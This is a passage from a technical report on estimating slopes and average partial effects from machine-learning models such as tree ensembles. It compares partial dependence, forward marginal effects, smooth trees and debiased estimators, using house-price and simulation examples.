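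The proof also treats each column of the data as a separate predictor. If a researcher adds a column for a squared term or a product of two predictors, the partial marginal effect is computed by changing one column while holding the related columns fixed, so the researcher has to combine the columns' separate effects.

### House prices in Ames

Cook and colleagues tested the method on about 3,000 houses sold in Ames, Iowa, between 2006 and 2010. They predicted the log of the sale price from floor area, age, lot area, garage area, bathrooms, bedrooms, fireplaces and the date of sale, with controls such as neighbourhood and central air conditioning. They fitted five models and measured out-of-sample fit by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

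| Model | R² in sample | R² out of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Random forest | 0.979 | 0.841 |
| Support vector machine | 0.914 | 0.839 |
| Neural network | 0.887 | 0.808 |

The linear regression predicts new sales almost as well as the best model and better than the neural network. The reason to use the other models here is therefore the shapes they find, not their accuracy.

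For the linear regression, the partial marginal effects match the coefficients, and the bootstrap standard errors are close to the usual ones.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Partial marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area (square feet) | 0.000235 | 0.000235 |
| Age (years) | −0.00242 | −0.00242 |
| Lot area (square feet) | 0.00000395 | 0.00000395 |
| Garage area (square feet) | 0.000201 | 0.000201 |
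| Bedrooms | 0.0142 | 0.0142 |
| Bathrooms | 0.0914 | 0.0913 |
| Bedrooms × bathrooms | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Fireplaces | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The outcome is the logarithm of price, so 100 more square feet go with a price about 2.4% higher. The partial marginal effect of a bedroom is 0.0142, but this is incomplete because an extra bedroom also raises the hand-made column that multiplies bedrooms by bathrooms. In a house with two bathrooms, the total effect of an extra bedroom is $0.0142 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.016$, so the model predicts a lower price.

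The support vector machine, which fits a smooth function, gave slopes that are easy to read and that vary in ways a single coefficient would average out. The premium for floor area peaks at about 2.5% per 100 square feet in houses of around 2,000 square feet, and falls to about zero beyond 5,000. Each additional year of age lowers the predicted price by about 0.4% in houses up to 25 years old and has almost no effect at 80. The premium for lot area disappears near 15,000 square feet.

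The slopes from the forest and the boosted trees were erratic. They were zero between cuts and spiked wherever a jump fell between two neighbouring evaluation points. On the chart for floor area, the vertical axis has to reach 0.010 per square foot, about forty times the least squares coefficient, while 0.0006 is enough for the smooth models. Evaluating the curve at fewer points makes the chart easier to read but less precise.

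Cook and colleagues therefore suggest reading the levels of the curve for tree ensembles, though they admit that this is more qualitative. This is a significant concession because they propose the slope as a coefficient for any machine learning model, and forests and boosting are the models economists are most likely to use on a table of this kind. The levels agree with the smooth models on the broad shapes. Predicted price falls steeply with age until about 35 years and only slightly after that, and lot area stops mattering beyond roughly 12,000 square feet.

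In their second application, on house sales around Boise, Idaho, boosting's slopes were again noisier than the neural network's, even though boosting predicted more accurately. For 2019 sales, it explained 82.8% of the out-of-sample variance, against 75.1% for the neural network and 74.7% for a linear regression. Both boosting and the neural network found a smaller premium for newly built homes in 2021 than in 2019, but the difference began with homes built after about 1980 in the neural network and after about 2010 in boosting.

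The earlier paper *Understanding Variable Effects from Black Box Prediction* (2016) uses partial dependence from tree ensembles to estimate a single number, the effect of a one-unit change in a predictor, averaged over the other predictors. It illustrates the method with a model of the age of abalone, a sea snail. One number is easier to report than a jagged chart, but it doesn't show where the jumps are. On the four-house curve, the average of all the one-unit changes between 80 and 150 m² is $145/70$, or about 2.1 thousand euros. Any other step curve that starts at 200 and ends at 345 over the same range has the same average.

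### Reporting the change instead of the slope

One response to the missing derivative is to stop looking for it. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argued that researchers should abandon derivatives and report forward marginal effects. These give the change in one observation's prediction when a predictor goes up by a stated step $h$:

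$$\text{FME}_{x,h} = \hat m(x_j + h,\, x_{-j}) - \hat m(x)$$

The result is in the units of the outcome and is not divided by $h$. The step may change several predictors at once, for example 5 more square metres and 1 kilometre less. For a categorical predictor, the effect is the change in prediction when the observation moves to a chosen category.

Scholbeck and colleagues start with curved models in general. People read a derivative as the effect of one more unit, which can be quite inaccurate, as in the logit example from the first section. On one curve that Scholbeck and colleagues draw, the error is almost as large as the change itself. Interpreting a derivative requires a step size even though computing it does not, and they would rather have the user state that size.

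The case against derivatives is even stronger for trees. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*, point out that most observations sit on a flat piece, where the derivative is zero, while a long enough step will often cross a jump. The spread of the effects then roughly indicates how many observations crossed a jump.

The four houses show how much the result depends on what counts as "long enough". The table gives the change in each house's predicted price, in thousands of euros, when its floor area increases.

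| House | Actual area (m²) | +10 m² | +20 m² | +40 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 110 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 15 | 40 |

The average forward marginal effect for a step of 40 m² is 40, but the partial dependence curve rises by 145 between 95 and 135 m². Both numbers are correct. The curve's rise is the change in the average prediction when all four houses go from 95 to 135 m², whereas the marginal effect is calculated by adding 40 m² to each house's own area. Scholbeck and colleagues prove that the two agree when the prediction is linear in the predictor.

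Long steps also move some observations outside the range of the data. With 40 m² more, C would have 170 m² and D 190 m², but the model was trained on no house above 150 m². *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) describes an R package from the same research group that can drop such cases. Dropping C and D here leaves A and B and doubles the average from 40 to 80. The choice of step therefore also affects which observations are included in the average.

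Scholbeck and colleagues recommend a step that makes sense in context, such as 5 kilograms of body weight if 1 kilogram would hardly matter medically. Without such context, they suggest one unit or a measure of spread such as the standard deviation. For a tree ensemble, the recommended step may still be shorter than the distance between cuts. Economists also often need a rate per unit, and dividing the change by the step produces the same unstable quotients described at the start of this section.

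### Whether half the step gives half the change

Suppose a model predicts that ten more years of age raise a patient's risk of diabetes by 5 percentage points. A reader might infer 2.5 points for five years. To check such inferences, Scholbeck and colleagues compare the model's prediction along the step with a straight line between its two ends. Their non-linearity measure is

$$\text{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \big(\hat m(x + th) - \hat m(x) - t\,\text{FME}\big)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(\hat m(x + th) - \bar m\big)^2\,dt}$$

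where $t$ runs from the start of the step to its end and $\bar m$ is the average prediction along the way. It works like an R² for the straight line. It equals 1 if the prediction follows the line exactly, and is negative if the constant $\bar m$ would describe the prediction better.

Scholbeck and colleagues use 0.9 as a strict threshold for "approximately linear". A single jump can't reach it, because its highest possible value is 0.67, which occurs when the jump comes halfway through the step, as it does in House A's 40 m² step. House B's jump comes a quarter of the way through and gives 0.22. Two equal, evenly spaced jumps give 0.83, and three give 0.91. A high value therefore means that the step crosses several cuts whose jumps roughly follow a straight line, which is also the condition for a meaningful finite difference. If the step crosses no cut, both integrals are zero and the measure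 is undefined.

Löwe and colleagues applied both tools to a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather and the calendar. They dropped 48 of the 731 days in the data because adding 5 °C would have left the observed range. On the remaining days, adding 5 °C raised predicted rentals by 307 on average. The largest single effect was 2,699, on a day when the temperature was 8 °C.

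The average effect of 1 °C was 58, and five times that is 290, so the average effect is nearly proportional to the size of the step. Individual effects are less linear. When Löwe and colleagues raised the temperature by 5 °C and lowered humidity by 10 percentage points, the non-linearity measure averaged 0.36, so a straight line poorly describes the forest's predictions between the two ends of a typical step.

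The average of 307 also combines positive and negative effects. Löwe and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to the forward marginal effects to find groups of days with similar effects. On days up to about 16 °C, a 5 °C increase is associated with an average of 728 more rentals, and on warmer days with 196 fewer. The standard deviation of the effects is 611 across all days, 437 in the cooler group and 355 in the warmer group.

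Scholbeck and colleagues recommend such subgroup averages over one global average. In their support vector machine model of Portuguese white wines, raising the pH by 0.3 changes the predicted quality score by roughly zero on average. The average change is +0.12 for wines with at most 11.4% alcohol and −0.39 for stronger ones. The split was the same in each of 500 random subsamples of the wines, but in general small changes in the data can easily alter a decision tree, and the user decides how many groups to look for.

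### Trees with gradual splits

Another approach changes the trees so that a derivative exists. Fonseca, Medeiros and colleagues (2018), in *BooST*, boost smooth transition trees, an older type of tree in which an observation belongs partly to both sides of a split. A logistic function sets the shares:

$$L(x;\gamma,c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(x-c)}}$$

$L$ is the share that goes above the cut $c$, and $1-L$ is the share that goes below. The parameter $\gamma$ controls the smoothness. A large $\gamma$ approximates the sharp split, and a small one spreads the transition over a wide range.

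Tree 1 of the four-house model predicts 200 up to 100 m² and 300 above. Its smooth version is

$$200\,(1-L) + 300\,L = 200 + 100\,L$$

The derivative of $L$ is $\gamma L(1-L)$, so the slope of the tree is $100\,\gamma L(1-L)$. At the cut, $L$ is one half and the slope is $25\gamma$.

| Floor area (m²) | Slope with $\gamma = 0.1$ | Slope with $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.05 | 0.002 |
| 95 | 2.35 | 3.51 |
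| 100 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The prediction rises by 100 in total for any value of $\gamma$, which determines only where the rise takes place. Smoothness plays the same role as the step length in a finite difference and affects the answer just as much.

In a tree with several splits, the weight of a leaf is the product of the shares along its path, and the product rule gives the derivative. In tree 2, the leaf with the value 60 has the weight $L_{\text{area}}(1-L_{\text{distance}})$, so its slope in area is

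$$60\,\gamma L_{\text{area}}(1-L_{\text{area}})(1-L_{\text{distance}})$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ for area and 1 for distance, the slope for a 130 m² house is 0.86 thousand euros per m² at 4 km from the centre and 0.01 at 10 km. These slopes show the interaction that the partial dependence curve averaged away. The derivative of the whole ensemble is the weighted sum of the trees' derivatives, so the model has an exact slope for every observation.

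Smooth trees take longer to grow than ordinary trees. The algorithm can split a leaf of an ordinary tree using only the observations in that leaf, but in a smooth tree every observation belongs partly to every leaf, so each new split uses all the data. When boosting, Fonseca and colleagues draw $\gamma$ at random for each split from a range that the user sets, instead of estimating it.

### How accurate the slopes are

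Simulated data have known slopes, so one can measure the error. Fonseca and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from each of two smooth functions, SXOR, which has many interactions, and SAND, which is a product of four logistic curves. They compared their method with a random forest, ordinary boosting and a small neural network, using finite differences to calculate the slopes of the forest and of ordinary boosting. The table shows the root mean squared errors on new data.

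| Function and sample size | Quantity | BooST | Forest | Boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SXOR, 300 | Prediction | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.190 | 0.184 |
| SXOR, 300 | Slope | 0.154 | 0.505 | 0.468 | 0.710 |
| SXOR, 1,000 | Prediction | 0.144 | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| SXOR, 1,000 | Slope | 0.107 | 0.437 | 0.363 | 0.352 |
| SAND, 300 | Prediction | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
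| SAND, 300 | Slope | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| SAND, 1,000 | Prediction | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| SAND, 1,000 | Slope | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.012 |

The last two rows matter most for this report. The forest predicts almost as well as BooST, with an error of 0.020 against 0.019, but its slope error is more than three times as large. Comparing only their predictions would not reveal this difference.

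The true slope in SXOR is $x_1 + 0.5 - 2x_2$, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 0.65, so guessing zero for every observation would give an error of about 0.65. The forest's error of 0.44 with 1,000 observations is modestly better than that, and the neural network's 0.71 with 300 observations is worse.

The comparison favours BooST to some extent. Both functions are smooth, as the method assumes, and Fonseca and colleagues set a different range of $\gamma$ for each. The errors for the forest and ordinary boosting also depend on the step size used in their finite differences.

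### Good predictions with bad slopes

Fonseca and colleagues then varied BooST's settings on very noisy data from a cosine function. Lowering the learning rate, which scales each tree's contribution, from 1 to 0.05 hardly changed the fitted curve. The estimated derivative improved markedly as they lowered the rate to 0.1, but at 0.05 the model had not converged after 1,000 trees. Trees with more than four splits gave similar predictions but worse derivatives.

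The range of $\gamma$ mattered most. With values between 10 and 100, the model fitted the sample far more closely than any other version, but its derivatives were very poor. Where data were sparse, slopes were also less accurate than predictions.

These results are a problem for the usual practice of tuning a model by choosing the settings that predict best. The application to Melbourne house prices shows why. It uses 5,926 sales from 2016 and 2017 and measures prediction error as a fraction of the error of a log-linear regression, here with ten-fold cross-validation.

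| Model | Relative prediction error |
|---|---|
| Log-linear regression | 1.000 |
| BooST, $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 5 | 0.742 |
| Random forest | 0.740 |
| Ordinary boosting | 0.724 |
| BooST, $\gamma$ from 2 to 10 | 0.722 |
| BooST, $\gamma$ from 5 to 25 | 0.706 |

The sharpest version of BooST predicted best, although its lead over ordinary boosting was not statistically significant. Fonseca and colleagues calculated their slopes from the smoothest version, which had the largest error of the tree models. This choice is consistent with their simulations, where smoother settings gave better derivatives. But the true slopes are unknown in real data, so no test on the Melbourne sales can confirm that the smoothest version's slopes are right.

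The slopes are plausible. For a typical house with three bedrooms and 157 m², placed at different points in the city, the predicted price of an extra square metre rises from close to zero on the outskirts to its highest near the centre. Fonseca and colleagues also estimated how the price changes with latitude and longitude, after removing distance to the centre from the predictors because a house cannot move north while that distance stays the same. The slopes with and without distance in the model had a correlation of about 0.9.

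Their other application estimates an Engel curve, the relationship between a household's total spending and the share it spends on food. Data on 23,932 Spanish households gave the textbook shape, in which the share falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the slope is negative throughout and approaches zero. The poorest households spend around 60% on food. The curves for households headed by men and by women hardly differ. The share falls faster for small households than for large ones at low levels of spending, and more slowly at high levels. This match with a well-known pattern is some evidence that the method works, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the expected shape is simple and many methods would find it.

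### Smoothing a forest that already exists

Many researchers already have a fitted forest and don't want to switch to slower trees. Liu, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing*, keep the forest unchanged and smooth its predictions. They replace the prediction at a point $x$ with the average prediction over random points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution of width $\lambda$ around $x$. For a tree, this average is exactly the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by the probability that a random point lands in that leaf.

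For tree 1 and a normal distribution, the smoothed prediction is $200 + 100\,\Phi\big((x-100)/\lambda\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its slope is the size of the jump times the normal density at the cut. With $\lambda = 10$ m², the slope is 4.0 thousand euros per m² at 100 m² and 3.5 at 95 m². With $\lambda = 5$ m², it is 8.0 and 4.8. Smoothing also moves predictions closer together, so the results are rescaled afterwards, and the slope has to be multiplied by the same factor.

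The theoretical justification for blurring is that it imitates uncertainty about where a cut belongs. Liu, Luong and colleagues show that if the true relationship is a single jump without noise, the estimated cut varies around the true one in proportion to $1/n$, for sample size $n$. This supports smoothing as a way to allow for misplaced cuts, but gives little support for using it to estimate slopes, because a relationship that jumps has no slope to recover and the justified amount of blurring shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

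The experiments covered ten public datasets, with 50 to 500 training observations and 100 repetitions for each combination. A smoothed forest of ten trees predicted better than the same forest without smoothing in about 93% of cases, and better than an ordinary forest of 100 trees in 64%. Relative to ten ordinary trees, smoothing reduced the squared error by a median of about 10%, and using 100 trees reduced it by 7.3%. On a dataset of real estate prices, the larger forest did better, with a reduction of 6.8% against 3.0% for smoothing.

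These are all prediction errors. The method chooses its smoothing widths by how well they predict the observations that each tree did not use in training, and the BooST results suggest that a width chosen this way can be too small for slopes. The paper's derivative formula is correct for the smoothed forest, but showing that this derivative is close to the true partial effect would require a test on simulated data with known slopes. Smoothed forests are also slower, because each prediction uses every leaf instead of one path through each tree. Liu, Luong and colleagues leave boosted trees to future work because their first experiments indicate that each tree would need its own rescaling.

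### Using the forest to find similar observations

A forest's prediction can be written as a weighted average of the training outcomes, with larger weights on observations that often share a leaf with the point of interest. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) uses these weights to fit a polynomial around each point, replacing the forest's step function, and takes the polynomial's derivative. It also changes the trees' splitting rule to suit this purpose.

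*Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability* (2025) builds the slope into the model. It divides the predictors into two groups, $X$ and $Z$. The outcome is linear in $X$, but the coefficients $\beta(Z)$ can vary in any way with $Z$. A forest with a linear regression in each leaf estimates these coefficients. In a housing application, floor area might be in $X$ and location in $Z$, and the model would give a price per square metre for every location.

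This produces a coefficient without a step length or smoothing width, but the researcher has to decide in advance which predictors have a linear effect. If the premium for floor area peaks at 2,000 square feet, as the support vector machine estimated in Ames, a model linear in floor area at each location will miss the peak.

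## Average partial effects and their standard errors

A slope from a tree ensemble, like a coefficient, needs a standard error to measure how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. Before computing it, an economist has to decide whether the slope estimates the effect in this fitted ensemble or the effect in the true regression function $m$.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, make the second target precise. They apply Friedman's partial dependence formula to $m$ itself, call the result the true curve $v(x)$, and treat the ensemble's curve $\hat v(x)$ as an estimate of it. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

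$$E\big[(v(x) - \hat v(x))^2\big] = \big(v(x) - E[\hat v(x)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}[\hat v(x)]$$

The expected squared error of the estimated curve is an average over all the models that the algorithm would produce from different training samples. It is the sum of the squared bias, which is the squared gap between the true curve and the algorithm's average curve, and the variance around that average. Computing the curve from a finite number of rows adds further sampling error.

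| Kind of interval | Variation it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | The rows used in the average | The curve of this fitted ensemble |
| Refitted models | The rows and the training sample | The algorithm's average curve |
| Debiased estimate | The whole sample, after a correction for bias | The average partial effect in the population |

### Intervals for a fixed model

For a fixed ensemble, the standard error of a point on the curve is the standard deviation of the individual predictions divided by the square root of the number of rows. In the four-house example, the predictions at 130 m² are 360, 360, 360 and 300 thousand euros. Their mean is 345 and the standard error is 15.

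This standard error can be very misleading. Partial dependence requires only the predictors, so one could compute the curve from a million houses with unknown prices. The standard error would then be close to zero even if the ensemble had been trained on only four sales.

The opposite mistake is to count only the uncertainty in the model. Molnar and colleagues simulated data from a linear relationship with five predictors, fitted the correct linear regression, and built 95% intervals for the partial dependence from the usual coefficient standard errors. The intervals covered the true curve only about 35% of the time, because they left out the sampling error in the averages of the other predictors. In a linear model, that error shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, so the usual intervals for the coefficients are still valid.

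### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap measures both sources of variation. Cook and colleagues use a version in which each round draws a new dataset from the original rows with replacement, keeping each outcome with its predictors. The researcher then refits the model from scratch and computes a new curve from the new rows. The standard deviation of the curves at a point is the standard error there, and the same calculation on the slopes of the curves gives standard errors for the slopes.

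Molnar and colleagues use a related procedure with fewer fits. They train about 15 models on resampled data, compute each curve on the rows that its model did not use, and report the average curve. If each of the $M$ models had its own fresh dataset, the variance of the average would be the variance between the curves divided by $M$. But the models share most of their data, so their errors are similar and averaging removes less of them. The corrected formula is

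$$\widehat{\text{Var}} = \left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{d=1}^{M}\big(\hat v_d(x) - \bar v(x)\big)^2$$

With 15 fits, each trained on 63.2% of the rows, the correction raises the first bracket from 0.067 to 0.65 and makes the interval about three times as wide. The bootstrap standard error in the previous paragraph does not need this correction because it is a standard deviation that is not divided by the number of fits.

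The table gives the share of 95% intervals that covered the algorithm's average curve in simulations with 1,000 observations and a non-linear relationship. Molnar and colleagues repeated the experiment 10,000 times.

| Model | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Fresh data for every fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
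| Single tree | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The correction is rough because it assumes that the similarity between two fitted models depends only on how many observations they share, which Molnar and colleagues admit is usually wrong. Adding more fits made coverage worse, since the formula's $1/M$ term keeps shrinking while the data contain no more information. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 fits.

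In an application to 918 heart patients, the curve from a single random forest had a bump in disease risk around age 50. Averaging over 15 refitted forests gave a smoother curve and a wider band, so part of the bump came from the particular fit. In both curves, the risk rose strongly around 55.

Missing data add further uncertainty, for example in household surveys, where people often decline to report their income. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, deleted up to 40% of the values in simulated data, filled the gaps in several ways, and refitted boosted trees 1,000 times. Filling each gap once left the partial dependence curves almost unbiased but made their confidence intervals too narrow, because it treated the imputed values as observed data. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap many times and adds the variation between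 the versions to the standard error, brought coverage close to that of complete data.

### The bias that refitting does not show

The coverage rates in the table are for the algorithm's average curve, as Molnar and colleagues say in a footnote. If that average differs from the true curve, intervals that cover the average 95% of the time may almost never cover the true curve.

For example, suppose houses with a garage sell for 100 thousand euros more on average. A boosted model starts from the mean price and in each round adds a tree that splits on whether the house has a garage, with the tree's predictions multiplied by 0.1. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after 20 rounds the model's estimate of the difference averages $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of the full amount, which is 88 thousand euros.

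Every bootstrap refit also stops after 20 rounds, so the resampled estimates are shrunk in the same way and their spread does not reflect the shortfall of 12. If the standard error of the raw price difference is 5, the 95% interval around the model's estimate includes 100 in about 21% of samples. With four times as much data and the same 20 rounds, the interval is half as wide and almost never includes 100.

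More rounds would remove this bias, but a model with many predictors would also fit more noise. Tuning for prediction leaves some bias in order to reduce variance. Molnar and colleagues prove that an unbiased algorithm gives an unbiased partial dependence curve, and they call the algorithm's unbiasedness a critical assumption that is difficult to test.

### The average partial effect

Debiased estimation gives up the curve and aims at a single number, the average partial effect. With $X$ for a continuous predictor of interest and $Z$ for all the others, it is

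$$\theta = E\left[\frac{\partial m(X,Z)}{\partial x}\right]$$

If the regression function is $\theta x + g(z)$ for some function $g$, this is the coefficient on $x$.

Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average Partial Effect Estimation Using Double Machine Learning*, describe $\theta$ as the average slope of the partial dependence plot. The two are equal when the predictors are independent or do not interact, but they can differ otherwise. For example, if $m = x^2 z$ and both predictors have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.5, the partial dependence on $x$ is $x^2$ times the mean of $z$, which is zero everywhere. The slope at each observation is $2xz$, which averages 1, so $\theta = 1$. An economist who wants the counterpart of a coefficient for the actual population should therefore use $\theta$ rather than the average slope of the curve.

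The definition of an average partial effect needs changing when the predictors are shares that sum to one, such as the racial composition of a school, because one share cannot rise while all the others stay fixed. In *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, Lundborg and Pfister (2026) instead have the researcher specify a path, such as a small move from the current composition towards equal shares. They then change variables so that only one coordinate moves along the path, which makes the effect an ordinary average partial effect.

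### Why plugging in the fitted model fails

The obvious estimate of $\theta$ is the average slope of the fitted model, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \partial \hat m(x_i,z_i)/\partial x$. This average is zero for a tree ensemble, and even for a smooth model it is biased by regularisation.

More data do not solve the second problem, because the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error. Suppose the model's typical error falls like $n^{-1/4}$, a respectable rate for a flexible method. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 observations reduces that error to about a third, while the standard error of an average falls to a tenth. The ratio of bias to standard error therefore roughly triples, and the confidence intervals become less reliable as the sample grows.

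### Deriving the correction

The correction uses a fact about averages of slopes. Let $p(x \mid z)$ be the density of $X$ among people with the same other predictors, and define the score as the slope of its logarithm:

$$\rho(x,z) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log p(x\mid z) = \frac{\partial p(x \mid z)/\partial x}{p(x\mid z)}$$

For any smooth function $g(x,z)$, integration by parts gives

$$\int \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\,p\,dx = \big[g\,p\big] - \int g\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\,dx$$

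The term in brackets disappears if $g\,p$ goes to zero at both ends of the distribution. Since $\partial p/\partial x = \rho p$, what remains is

$$E\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right] = -E[\rho\, g]$$

An average slope can therefore be computed without taking any derivative of $g$. Now let $g$ be the model's error, $m - \hat m$. The left side is the amount by which the plug-in estimate falls short of $\theta$. On the right side, the outcome $Y$ can replace $m$, because the noise in $Y$ averages to zero at every $(x,z)$. This gives

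$$\theta = E\left[\frac{\partial \hat m(X,Z)}{\partial x} - \rho(X,Z)\,\big(Y - \hat m(X,Z)\big)\right]$$

The estimator replaces the expectation with a sample average and $\rho$ with an estimate $\hat\rho$. It averages the derivative of the fit minus the product of the score and the residual.

The correction is easiest to understand when $X$ is normally distributed given $Z$, with mean $\mu(z)$ and standard deviation $s(z)$. The score is then $-(x-\mu(z))/s(z)^2$, and if $s$ is constant, the correction equals the slope from regressing the model's residuals on the part of $X$ that the other predictors do not explain. Suppose a square metre is worth 2 thousand euros and a shrunken model has a slope of 1.76. Its residuals then rise by 0.24 for each extra square metre, and the correction adds this 0.24 back to the slope.

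The score is an estimate too, but its errors do limited damage. The bias that remains is

$$E\big[(\rho - \hat\rho)(m - \hat m)\big]$$

which is a product of two errors. If the estimated score in the example is 10% too small, the correction adds 0.216 instead of 0.24 and the result is 1.976, an error of 1.2% where the plug-in was off by 12%. If either the score or the model is exactly right, the bias is zero, a property that statisticians call double robustness.

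A model fits its own training data too well, so Klyne and Shah split the data into five parts, fit the model and the score on four of them, evaluate the formula on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The standard error is the standard deviation of the $n$ individual terms divided by $\sqrt n$. They prove that the confidence interval is valid in large samples if the product of the mean squared errors of the model and the score shrinks faster than $1/n$ and the estimated derivative converges to the true one.

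The requirement that $g\,p$ vanish at the ends excludes some common variables, such as age in a survey of adults, whose density doesn't fall to zero at 18. The extreme case is a predictor spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its score is zero throughout, so the correction is too. For a single such predictor, $\theta$ equals $m(1) - m(0)$ and depends only on the two end points. Klyne and Shah note that no estimator can reach the usual $1/\sqrt n$ accuracy in such cases.

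### Smoothing the steps

The formula still needs a derivative of $\hat m$. Klyne and Shah obtain one with the same kind of smoothing that Liu, Luong and colleagues apply to forests, but only along $X$. If $\tilde m$ is the original ensemble, $h$ is the bandwidth and $W$ is a standard normal variable, then

$$\hat m_h(x,z) = E\big[\tilde m(x + hW,\, z)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial \hat m_h(x,z)}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{h}\,E\big[W\,\tilde m(x+hW,\,z)\big]$$

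Both formulas use only the ensemble's predictions at shifted values of $x$, and Klyne and Shah find that 101 evenly spaced shifts are enough. The method therefore works for both forests and boosted trees without changing how they are trained.

With the other predictors fixed at $z$, the ensemble is a staircase in $x$ with jumps of height $\Delta_j(z)$ at thresholds $c_j$. Smoothing turns each jump into a bell-shaped slope of total area $\Delta_j(z)$, centred on its threshold. Averaging these slopes over the distribution of $X$ gives

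$$E\left[\frac{\partial \hat m_h}{\partial x}\,\Big|\, Z = z\right] = \sum_j \Delta_j(z) \int \frac{1}{h}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-c_j}{h}\right) p(x\mid z)\,dx \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_j \Delta_j(z)\, p(c_j \mid z)$$

as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Each jump contributes its height times the density of the predictor at the threshold.

The prediction of tree 1 in the four-house model jumps by 100 thousand euros at 100 m². Suppose floor areas are normally distributed with mean 110 m² and standard deviation 20 m².

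| Bandwidth (m²) | Slope at 95 m² | Slope at 100 m² | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 4.84 | 7.98 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 39.9 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 399 | 1.76 |

The slopes at individual points go to zero or infinity, but their average converges to 1.76, which is 100 times the density of 0.0176 at the threshold. The average slope of a tree ensemble is therefore much better defined than its slope for any one house. Finite differences have the same limit because a short step moves only the houses just below the threshold across it, and their share of all houses divided by the step length is approximately the density.

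In a real sample, the bandwidth still affects how noisy the average is. With 1,000 houses, only three or four would lie within 0.1 m² of the threshold, so an average with a bandwidth of 0.1 m² depends on those few houses.

Klyne and Shah prove that, for a wide range of bandwidths, the derivative converges and the ensemble's prediction error keeps its rate. If the mean squared prediction error shrinks like $n^{-\alpha}$, the bandwidth can shrink like $n^{-\gamma}$ for any $\gamma$ in $[\alpha/4, \alpha/2)$. The result requires that the true relationship have a suitably bounded second derivative in $x$, which rules out real jumps, and that the density of $X$ have tails no thinner than those of a normal distribution.

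In practice, the bandwidth is the largest one whose cross-validated error is within two standard errors of the lowest. The fit is then at least as smooth as the one that predicts best, which is a sensible precaution given the BooST experiments.

### Estimating the score

The score is harder to estimate than the regression function because it involves the derivative of a density divided by that density. Klyne and Shah cite a result on how fast the error can shrink in joint estimates of the score of several variables. With nine other predictors and a moderately smooth score, a thousand times as much data reduces the squared error by a factor of less than three, compared with about sixteen for a single variable.

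They get to the single-variable problem by assuming that the other predictors affect only the centre and the spread of $X$:

$$X = \mu(Z) + s(Z)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $Z$. The score is then

$$\rho(x,z) = \frac{1}{s(z)}\,\rho_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{x - \mu(z)}{s(z)}\right)$$

so the work reduces to three estimates. One regression predicts $X$ from $Z$, a second predicts the size of the errors from the first, and a smooth curve estimates the score of the scaled errors. Klyne and Shah use XGBoost for the first, decision trees for the second and a smoothing spline for the third. They prove that the squared error of the whole score is at most a multiple of the sum of the three squared errors.

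The assumption fails if the shape of the distribution varies, for instance if floor areas have one peak in the suburbs and two in the centre. The resulting bias may be small relative to the standard error in a modest sample but matter a good deal in a very large one. Klyne and Shah suggest dividing the data into regions where the assumption roughly holds, but leave this to future work.

### How well the intervals cover

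Klyne and Shah tested the method in 18 simulated settings, 1,000 times each. The settings combined six predictor distributions with outcomes that were linear in $X$, non-linear in $X$, or non-linear with an interaction. Five of the distributions were artificial, with 1,000 observations and nine predictors besides $X$. The sixth used real data on the income and characteristics of 9,915 American households, where the location–scale assumption may not hold.

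Their 95% intervals covered the true $\theta$ at least 87% of the time in every setting and close to 95% in most. A competing method that used a simple numerical difference for the derivative and a quadratic form for the score often had slightly narrower intervals, but it was noticeably biased in most settings and its coverage fell to 78% in the worst one. Debiased estimation that assumed an effect linear in $X$ performed excellently when the effect was linear, but its coverage could otherwise fall to zero. Coverage for ordinary least squares was far below 95% in every setting.

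Klyne and Shah then used the real outcome in the household data, net financial assets, and estimated the average partial effect of income.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
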